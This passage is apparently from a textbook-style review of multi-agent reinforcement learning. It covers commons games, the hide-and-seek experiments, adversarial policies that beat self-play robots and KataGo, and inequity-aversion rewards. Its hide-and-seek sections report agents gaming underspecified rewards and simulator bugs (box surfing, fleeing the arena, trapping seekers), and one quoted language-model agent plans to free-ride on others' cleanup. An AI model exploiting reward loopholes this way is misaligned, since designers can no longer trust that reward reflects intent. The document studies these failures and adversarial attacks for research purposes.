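The open map has no natural borders, and the twelve agents are normally equally armed. To find out whether an agent would claim part of the map, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one. That agent learned to stay in a small area, such as a corner of the map, and hit others that came in. Inside the area it harvested at a rate that kept the apples growing. The other eleven roamed the rest of the map and generally depleted it. The armed agent collected more apples per episode than they did, even though it covered less ground.

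An agent that controls a patch is in nearly the same position as the lone agent on the small map. An apple it leaves will probably still be there later, along with the new growth it helped produce. Economists make the same argument for private ownership, which is that an owner who alone profits from the future yield has a reason to protect it. Perolat and colleagues cite territories in real fisheries and human participants in similar computer games, who often divided the resource among themselves.

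The result only partly supports that argument, because the experimenters created the imbalance of power. The eleven unarmed agents could neither resist an owner nor claim territory themselves. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to exclude others and then harvest its territory with restraint, but equally powerful agents might not divide the commons so neatly.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam and the walls differed. Perolat and colleagues compared four maps:

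- In the basic map, walls enclosed several regions of apples, each with a single entrance.
- A second map had the same kind of walls, but the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster.
- In a third, each region had two additional entrances.
- In the fourth, the interior walls were gone.

The basic map, the map with extra entrances and the map without walls had the same number and arrangement of apples, so differences in results came from how easily an agent could keep others out. Equality was lower where exclusion was easier. An agent could guard a region with one entrance from a single place, and the first to learn this could take most of the apples for a long time.

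To see whether an early lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards from then on. Only the later rewards are informative, because the best of twelve agents in the selection period may just have been lucky. On the maps without walls or with extra entrances, the early leader had no lasting advantage. On the basic map the other agents eventually caught up, but on the map with one richer region the early leader stayed ahead.

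Inequality thus came from differences in both the agents' skill and the fertility of their regions. Other agents could also learn to guard an entrance, which reduced the first learner's lead, but learning did not make the poorer regions more fertile.

In principle, agents could share a walled region more fairly by taking turns in it and harvesting just as carefully, for the same total return. *Melting Pot 2.0*, which includes a similar map, notes that this would require a good deal of trust, and that its developers had never seen agents learn it spontaneously. Their main score, the average return per agent, would not have rewarded turn-taking, since it does not depend on how the apples are distributed. A nearly emptied patch is also much harder to restore in later versions of Harvest than in the original. In the 2022 collection, a spot with one apple nearby regrows with a probability of 0.001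 per step, a tenth of the 2017 rate.

### What each agent gains by tagging

Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams to compare agents that tag with agents that do not. Using policies from early and late in training, they mixed the two kinds in groups of twelve, ranging from all taggers to all non-taggers, and recorded the average returns of each kind.

After 500 episodes, every agent that changed from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers. It stayed out of fights and removed no rivals, so more agents were left harvesting the same apples. After 3,000 episodes, once a group had more than five non-taggers, an additional one still lowered the returns of the other non-taggers but raised those of the taggers, plausibly because taggers can remove a non-tagger without having to dodge its fire.

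In the later diagram, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixed group. Perolat and colleagues conclude that tagging is the better choice whatever the others do, which makes a group of twelve taggers the only Nash equilibrium. But this compares different agents in the same group, and an agent that switches also changes the group. Above five non-taggers, the conclusion still follows, because each additional non-tagger lowers the others' returns, so an agent that stopped tagging would earn slightly less than the non-taggers had been earning. With fewer non-taggers, the comparison does not show whether tagging is the better choice.

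According to the paper, the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers and five taggers, though a NIPS reviewer thought the curve looked higher at six of each. Either way, the best group was mixed, because some tagging kept the harvest within what the map could sustain, while a group in which everyone tagged lost too much to fighting. Agents that each pursued their own reward would therefore fight more than was good for the group, so the equilibrium was poor even though the apples survived.

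### Whether the recovery counts as cooperation

If cooperation means only a high total return for the group, then both the mature agents and the first-phase agents cooperated, even though the first-phase agents had not yet learned to do anything together. The mature agents collected more than twice as many apples as agents did at the low point, and they did not use up the supply.

A stricter definition requires an agent to give something up for the others' benefit, which here means leaving apples it could have taken. The open-map experiment gives little sign of this. Perolat and colleagues write that the tragedy was "solved" (their quotation marks) by reducing the number of active agents below what the environment could support. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also attribute the sustainability in the 2017 result to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, and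 take this as a reason to try reputation instead. Caftory and colleagues, by contrast, say that agents in the mature phase adopt more sustainable ways of harvesting. That description fits the armed agent in its own territory better than the agents on the open map, though even the armed agent held back for its own benefit.

The Schelling diagrams cannot settle the question either, because they compare tagging with not tagging. The dilemma in a commons comes from the choice between taking an apple and leaving it, and none of the policies compared was selected for restraint. It would be a mistake to treat non-taggers as the cooperators, since agents trained without the beam were the ones that kept running out of apples.

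Hits could still support cooperation if the agents aimed them at overharvesters, as a community might punish someone who breaks a fishing rule. Perolat and colleagues report no such pattern. Their agents fired at first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. They treated any agent in the way as a competitor, whether or not it harvested carefully.

A direct test of whether the agents had learned restraint would be to freeze the mature policies, let the beam fire without removing anyone, and measure how long the apples last. If the agents had learned restraint, the supply should last much longer than it did during the tragedy. If it ran out just as quickly, only the removals had been preserving it. The published control does not settle this, because its agents never had the beam and may have learned to harvest differently from the start.

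One later map allows cooperation in the stricter sense, but only between partners. In the Partnership version of Harvest in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the apple region has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents. Together they keep out everyone else, and each must rely on the other to guard its side and not to overharvest. To train some agents as good partners, the developers supplemented the reward for apples with a penalty for crossing into the partner's half of the room.

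## Hide-and-seek: competition, counter-strategies and simulator exploits

In the commons game, the agents ruined their shared resource as they became more skilled. Competition can also make agents more inventive, because each new skill gives opponents a reason to learn a counter-strategy. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders learned to build shelters and the seekers learned to break into them, although neither behavior was explicitly rewarded. Some winning moves relied on errors in the simulator.

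### The rules and the reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees what is in a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view.

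A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If no hider is ever seen during those steps, each hider earns 144 points. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets a penalty of −10. Agents get no reward for moving or locking objects.

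Apart from the penalty, one team's gain is the other's loss, so no change in outcome can benefit both teams, and they face no social dilemma. Teammates always receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest, although they still have to coordinate.

### How the agents trained

Baker and colleagues used self-play, with one network controlling every hider and seeker. As the hiders improved, so did the seekers they played against. Agents learn more from opponents of similar skill, whom they can sometimes beat. A beginner facing an expert would lose almost every game and learn little about which actions help.

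Self-play produces an autocurriculum when one side's new strategy becomes the other side's next task. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) argues that such a process could in theory continue without end, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and what the agents can learn, and both limits mattered in hide-and-seek.

The agents learned with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes it more likely, but stops increasing its probability within an update once it has risen by 20%. During training, the critic received information about the whole arena, including whatever was hidden from the agent. Each agent acted only on its own observations and memory, but the critic's extra information meant that they were not independent learners like those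 in Gathering.

The discount factor was 0.998, so a point earned on the first step after the preparation phase still counts for about 0.83 points at the start of the game. With the factor of 0.99 used in Gathering, it would count for 0.38. The higher factor makes it easier for hiders to learn to start building a shelter early.

### Six stages of strategy

The agents went through six stages. The episode counts are approximate running totals. Those up to the fifth stage come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

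| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | from the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, as a shelter | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
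| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

Each behaviour became worthwhile only because of the one before it. While hiders were running in the open, a seeker that stopped to drag a ramp would have wasted time. Once the hiders sat behind locked boxes, chasing no longer worked, but seekers could use a ramp to get in. Locking the ramps takes up part of the hiders' preparation time, so it is worthwhile only against seekers that use them.

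A ramp locked at the edge of the arena cannot be moved, but a seeker can still climb it. If the seeker first brings a box to the ramp, it can step from the ramp onto the box and ride the box across the floor. The hiders responded by locking every box they did not need for their shelter.

Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end with ramp defence. Even after the hiders discovered surf defence, their reward kept falling, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Because a new strategy can appear without a visible gain in reward, the researchers also tracked how often agents moved and locked objects.

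### How much depended on the training

All three seeds of the main experiment went through the same progression. In a test of scale, the standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion frames) and 34 hours on a large distributed system to reach ramp defence. Each update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allowed.

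Restricting the critic to the agent's own observations also limited progress, and the agents got no further than ramp use with the same amount of compute. The rules and rewards were identical in all these runs, so incentives alone do not determine how far an arms race goes.

The researchers also made the arena less varied. All six stages still appeared in games with one hider, one seeker, seven boxes of fixed shape and random walls. Without walls, the full-sized teams reached four stages and the one-against-one games only two, in which hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues attribute the missing stages to reduced randomness. But removing the walls also takes away something to build against. In a simpler arena where the inner walls were fixed and only the doors moved, agents still progressed from chasing to ramp defence. The presence of walls may therefore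 matter as much as their variety.

A variant with food shows a similar limit. Hiders could earn extra points by eating while hidden, but the food kept reappearing at new places within a central square. The hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth of the arena's length, but when its sides were a quarter of that length, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The larger fort may have been impossible to finish in time, or too hard to discover by trial and error.

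### Tool use and errors in the simulator

Building forts, climbing ramps and locking ramps away all use the objects as the designers intended, but box surfing depends on a mistake in the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was not on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and propel both of them across the floor. The reward depended only on who was visible, so it did not require the seekers to move in physically plausible ways.

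OpenAI, where the team worked, wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The technology publisher Packt relayed three further examples from the company's account:

- Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The reward paid them for being out of sight but left out the requirement to stay in the game.
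- Hiders removed ramps from the arena altogether by abusing the way the simulator handles objects in contact. The reward treated this the same as locking a ramp at the edge, because both kept the seekers out.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp held at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. As with box surfing, the reward left out how a seeker may get over a wall.

The runaway hiders are the clearest case of an underspecified reward, and the −10 penalty corrected it. For the other behaviours, correcting the physics would be simpler than penalising every impossible movement, because the designers would have to foresee each one.

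Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid, but they also count it as a stage in the growth of complexity. The final stage is a defence against surfing, so two of the six stages depend on a flaw in the simulator. With a correct movement rule, the progression might have ended at the fourth stage, as the team had first expected.

In another variant, the hiders exploited the rules without breaking the simulated physics. Seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 pieces of food they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The reward measured only food lost, so it did not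 reflect the assumption that the seekers would be able to play. Penalizing hiders for going near the outer wall changed how long they took to learn this strategy, but they still trapped the seekers.

### Curiosity as an alternative

A single agent can also learn to handle objects if it receives an intrinsic reward for novelty. Intrinsic rewards for equal payoffs or for influence on others, by contrast, depend on the other agents. Baker and colleagues tested two methods of rewarding novelty in the same simulated physical world, without the hide-and-seek game.

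Count-based exploration rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The bonus was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a lot and often shifted the boxes. When the state also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, or contained everything that agents observe in hide-and-seek, the agent moved the boxes much less.

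The number of possible states helps to explain this. The method sorts each measurement into 30 bins, so the two coordinates of one box give 900 combinations. Adding one angle and two velocity components raises this to 24.3 million. Almost anything the agent does then leads to a new state, so the bonus no longer favours moving boxes.

Random network distillation measures novelty without counting. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the reward. With the full set of observations, this method did slightly better than counting.

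Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may cope better than novelty-seeking with complex environments, because nobody has to specify which features of the world are interesting. The novelty-seeking agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, whereas the hiders built shelters. However, the designers of hide-and-seek supplied ramps, lockable boxes and a period for building, and games with fewer of these features would have given the agents less to discover.

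### What carried over to other tasks

To find out whether the agents had acquired general skills, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tests and compared them with agents pretrained by count-based exploration and agents trained from scratch.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained on novelty at tracking how many boxes had disappeared to each side. In building a shelter around a cylinder, they matched the final performance of agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer to reach it.

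The shelter result is the most revealing because the hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. On the two building tests, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. Memory improved more clearly, with agents from the sixth stage scoring 20% higher than those from the first at locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in the new tests, the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects and places, but not their skill in handling objects, which was specific to the game.

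Outside experts were divided. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the AI firm Nnaisense told Quanta Magazine that, after earlier successes in video games, he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work. Danny Lange of the video game company Unity Technologies called the tool use impressive and expected it to become more complex. The transfer tests only weakly support that expectation.

### Whether the last stage is an equilibrium

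No further strategy appeared after the surf defence, and Baker and colleagues think the environment is unlikely to yield more than these six. The teams may have reached a Nash equilibrium, or each may simply have been unlikely to find the next improvement. A long pause doesn't rule out a better strategy. After the hiders learned the ramp defence, some 270 million episodes passed before the seekers discovered box surfing, although it had been possible all along.

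In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium policy can expect at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, and a player can secure it by choosing each move with probability 1/3. A player who always chooses rock loses 1 point per round to an opponent who responds with paper. A policy's exploitability is the most its expected score can fall below the value of the game.

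Baker and colleagues do not report testing how exploitable the final hiders are by freezing them and training new seekers against them from scratch. Other researchers have run this test on agents trained by self-play in sports and in Go.

### Unusual opponents in simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but could not see inside its network.

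In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner, which instead always saw the blocker in a typical starting position. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse against the normal one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw it do. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of games.

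The attack had mixed results in sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which beat one victim but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attack was also much weaker when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its victim, but four legs may also make a wrestler harder to topple.

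Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained adversary then beat the improved runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the runner's extra training had at least forced the adversary to make physical contact.

### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were not especially capable, and more skilled agents might not have had the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. It plays better when it is set to examine more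 positions, called visits.

The adversary trained on games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong KataGo, so training started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

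A second adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level of play well beyond the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games even when the standard KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

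Amateur players easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking by strength fits all three results. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

This weakness comes from how KataGo learned, not from its reward. It was trained only to win, which is what its designers wanted. An idealised form of self-play provably approaches an equilibrium, but a real program mostly faces opponents that play as it does. If those opponents never try to capture a large ring of stones, the program doesn't learn to defend one.

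### Attempts at a defence

The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost nearly every game. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence in later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

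| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

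The defences did help. The adversary with the elongated ring won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people find about equally easy to counter. The programs had learned to recognise the particular rings they were trained against, but not the danger of rings in general.

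The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, because playing against a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They propose training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different strategies. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited the number of attacks the program could practise against.

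More recent work has broadened autocurricula to change the environment along with the opponents. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) pits an attacker that generates challenges against a team of defenders, and reports that coordinated strategies quickly emerge on both sides. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), an AI model analyzes videos of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft and recommends their next task. This worked better than choosing tasks based on signals of how well the agents were learning.

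*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) is more directly relevant to the weakness in Go. It tests agents in unfamiliar environments against unfamiliar opponents, and compares MAESTRO, a joint curriculum, with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. Testing agents against unfamiliar opponents is useful, but less demanding than testing them against an opponent trained to beat a particular agent.

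## Inequity aversion: rewarding agents for caring about unequal payoffs

Hughes and colleagues gave agents an intrinsic reward based on an economic theory of why people dislike unequal outcomes. Groups of five agents with this reward learned to keep a shared river clean and to stop stripping a shared orchard, although in the orchard they lost a lot of reward to fines. The method assumes that agents can observe one another's rewards and are similar to one another. Later experiments have relaxed both assumptions.

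### Cleanup and a new version of Harvest

In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point each from a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, with new waste appearing with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and at 40% they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the field and clears some of the waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no points, so the agents face a public goods dilemma like the earlier river example.

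The game is still commonly used, according to *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), and still difficult. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested agents run by language models in more open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and no model fully resolved either dilemma. One agent in Cleanup wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

Harvest keeps the rule from the commons game that apples regrow faster near other apples, but regrowth is slower and there are five agents instead of twelve. In both Cleanup and Harvest, hitting another agent with the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the victim, and a miss has no penalty. The victim stays in play, so fines cannot reduce the number of harvesters, unlike removals in the 2017 experiment. Each fine also lowers the collective return by 51 points, equal to 51 apples.

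### The formula and its extension to many steps

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that some people value their own payoff but dislike both earning less than others and earning more. For player i in a group of N, their utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × (sum over the others of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − β/(N − 1) × (sum over the others of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff and rⱼ is another player's. The weight α applies when the player is behind (disadvantageous inequity), and β applies when the player is ahead (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues compare the two aversions to envy and guilt, though these are only convenient labels for two terms in a formula. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, although the evidence for this is mixed.

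The formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a Markov game receive rewards at different times. Two equally successful agents seldom eat an apple on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would show inequality all the time. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals in which older rewards count for less:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The discount factor γ and a second factor λ set how quickly old rewards fade. On each step, the agent learns from

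uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × (sum of max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0)) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0))

The subscripts in the last term of the published equation are garbled. The form given here, own minus other, matches the original utility.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose five agents have smoothed rewards of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 under these settings. The leader is 3 points ahead of each of the four others, so it loses 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15. Each of the others is 3 points behind the leader and level with the rest, so it loses 5/4 × 3 = 3.75.

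The leader's 0.15 penalty matters, even though an apple is worth 1 point, because it recurs on every step until the lead has faded. If smoothed rewards shrink by 2.5% per step, one apple adds 40 to the leader's smoothed reward, summed over all steps. At a weight of 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of all the others eventually loses 2 points to the penalty from that apple, or about 1.4 points after discounting at 0.99 per step. Eating while far ahead can therefore leave an agent with a net loss.

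### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of independent learners with A3C, a policy-gradient method. Without the extra reward, the groups failed in both games. The two kinds of inequity aversion then helped in different places:

| Game | Aversion to being ahead (guilt) | Aversion to being behind (envy) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain when all five agents have it | No improvement |
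| Harvest | Small gain when all five agents have it | Large gain, even with one such agent |

In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents kept clearing large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. A guilty agent is penalized for being ahead, and the fastest way to reduce that penalty is to clean, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others and lets them catch up. An envious agent has a reason to fine agents that stay in the field. The fine makes staying there less attractive, but it does not teach the fined agent to go to the water and clean.

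In Harvest, a cooperative agent has to leave apples unpicked. Guilt is an unreliable signal for this because an agent's lead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly. But other agents can fine an agent while it is overharvesting. One envious agent was enough to keep the orchard productive, because the other four learned to avoid its fines.

Under the formula, whether a fine is worthwhile for an envious agent depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the smoothed rewards are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and an agent with 1 fines the leader. The leader drops far below it, but the agent's own smoothed reward falls to 0, which puts it 1 point behind each of the three others. Its envy penalty is 3.75 both before and after, so it gains nothing. If the leader has 10 instead, the penalty falls from 11.25 to 3.75 on that step, and the agent loses 1 point by fining. Envious agents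 therefore have most reason to fine those who are far ahead, which in Harvest often means those who are eating fastest.

Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation that this policing produced in Harvest grossly inefficient, because fines cancelled much of the reward the group earned by eating apples. Envy can also be purely destructive. In a two-player test, one agent began with half as many apples as the other and could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, since it earned them nothing, but envious ones did. In another test, guilty agents gave away apples that they could have eaten.

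The gains in Harvest may not last either. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that the collective reward of inequity-averse agents rose quickly but then settled well below its peak. Agents with a combined preference for altruism and fairness learned more slowly, but their collective reward ended at about the same level as that peak.

### An early signal of later harm

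Overharvesting does its harm long after an agent eats the apple, and linking the harm to the action is a temporal credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues propose that inequity aversion helps by providing an earlier signal. A selfish action puts the agent ahead in the short term, so it soon brings a penalty for being ahead or a fine from an envious agent.

To test this, they delayed the intrinsic reward, and the benefit disappeared for both guilty agents in Cleanup and envious agents in Harvest. The preference was the same, so its effect depended on when the agent received the penalty. This supports their account but also suggests that fairness may not be essential. An immediate bonus for clearing waste might work equally well in Cleanup, although the designer would have to know in advance that cleaning was useful.

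Hughes and colleagues also give a short theoretical argument for why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If x of the N agents cooperate, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N, so each defector is (d − c)x/N ahead of the average. A guilt penalty with weight w reduces the defector's payoff to

d − w(d − c)x/N

This is less than c when x/N is greater than 1/w. With a weight of 2, cooperation becomes the better choice once more than half the group cooperates. The weight has to be above 1. The simulations use 0.05, which can be enough only because the penalty accumulates over many steps. If nobody cooperates, nobody is behind, and the penalty is zero. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators toward whom defectors can feel guilt, while in Harvest agents first learn to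 defect.

### Selfish neighbours and evolved preferences

The penalty changes the payoff only for agents that have it, so a selfish agent still earns d and can take advantage of the guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since nearly the whole group has to be guilty for cooperation to succeed. They also had to set the weights, and the number of agents that have them, by hand.

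Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used evolution to set the weights of a small reward network, which turned the smoothed rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned policies within episodes, while over a longer period the more successful reward networks spread through a population of 50, with small random changes. The experiments varied whether each agent had its own reward network and how players were grouped.

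| Reward network | Grouping of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected for that agent's return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better than random grouping |
| One per agent, selected for that agent's return | Cooperators with cooperators | About as good as hand-set inequity aversion |
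| One for all five players, selected for the group's return | Random | About as good as hand-set inequity aversion |

When each agent had its own network and met random partners, the networks tended to become selfish as they evolved. An agent that cleans for the benefit of strangers gives up reward, so selection for individual success works against the preference that made it clean. Hughes and colleagues saw guilty agents fail in mixed groups, and in this experiment the preference did not spread.

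Grouping cooperators together protects them, but it requires a reliable sign of who cooperates. As this sign, Wang and colleagues used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning or, in Harvest, how far its return was below the group's average. Sharing one reward network removes the need for such a sign. It also means no agent in the group has more selfish preferences than the rest, so the experiment does not test whether the agents could withstand a selfish newcomer.

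Evolution replaced the hand-set weights, but the researchers still chose to have the shared networks compete on the group's total return. The evolved networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply rewarding agents when others receive rewards, while the Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because it also had to discourage overharvesting. This fits the earlier finding that the two games call for different preferences, so weights tuned for one game may not work in another.

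### When equal payoffs are the wrong target

Inequity aversion treats a difference in rewards as a sign that someone is cooperating less. That inference fails when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and receives five extra years whatever the two prisoners choose.

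| Outcome for the prisoner | First offender | Prisoner with a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 0 | −5 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | −3 | −8 |

If the convicted prisoner betrays a cooperating first offender, the convicted prisoner gets −5 and the first offender gets −3. Inequity aversion then penalises the first offender for being ahead and the convicted prisoner for being behind, so the envy term encourages the convicted prisoner to do more harm.

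Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's payoff to its own range, by subtracting the agent's lowest payoff and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest. The betrayer's −5 becomes 1, the top of its range, and the victim's −3 becomes 0, the bottom. In simulations, where these limits are unknown, they use the highest and lowest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far.

They tested this in a version of Harvest with ten agents and the original beam, which removes its target instead of fining it. Five agents received 0.5 points per apple and five received 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, incurred large penalties and stopped moving. A related method, social value orientation, rewards an agent for keeping a chosen ratio between its own reward and the others'. When that ratio was set to equality, low-reward agents targeted high-reward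 ones with the beam. With the corrected comparison, both types of agent harvested more sustainably, and the low-reward agents no longer targeted the high-reward ones.

The correction further gave each agent's social penalty its own weight, so that agents with more influence on the environment can have a stronger incentive to cooperate. It also had agents compare themselves with others using only reports from the agents they can see, which pass on the latest information they received about the rest. The researchers still choose the weights by hand, and the reports still contain information about rewards.

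Measuring agents against their own ranges also builds in a view of fairness. Two agents at the top of their ranges count as equal even if one earns three times as much as the other, so the method protects cooperation between unequal agents without reducing the inequality. It could also mislead when an agent's range reflects how others have treated it. An agent that rivals have always kept away from the apples will have a low maximum, so it can reach the top of its range with very few apples.

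### Judging others without seeing their rewards

Hughes and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, let every agent see the others' rewards. A simulator can supply those rewards, but a car made by one company cannot read the objectives of a car made by another. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces the observed rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

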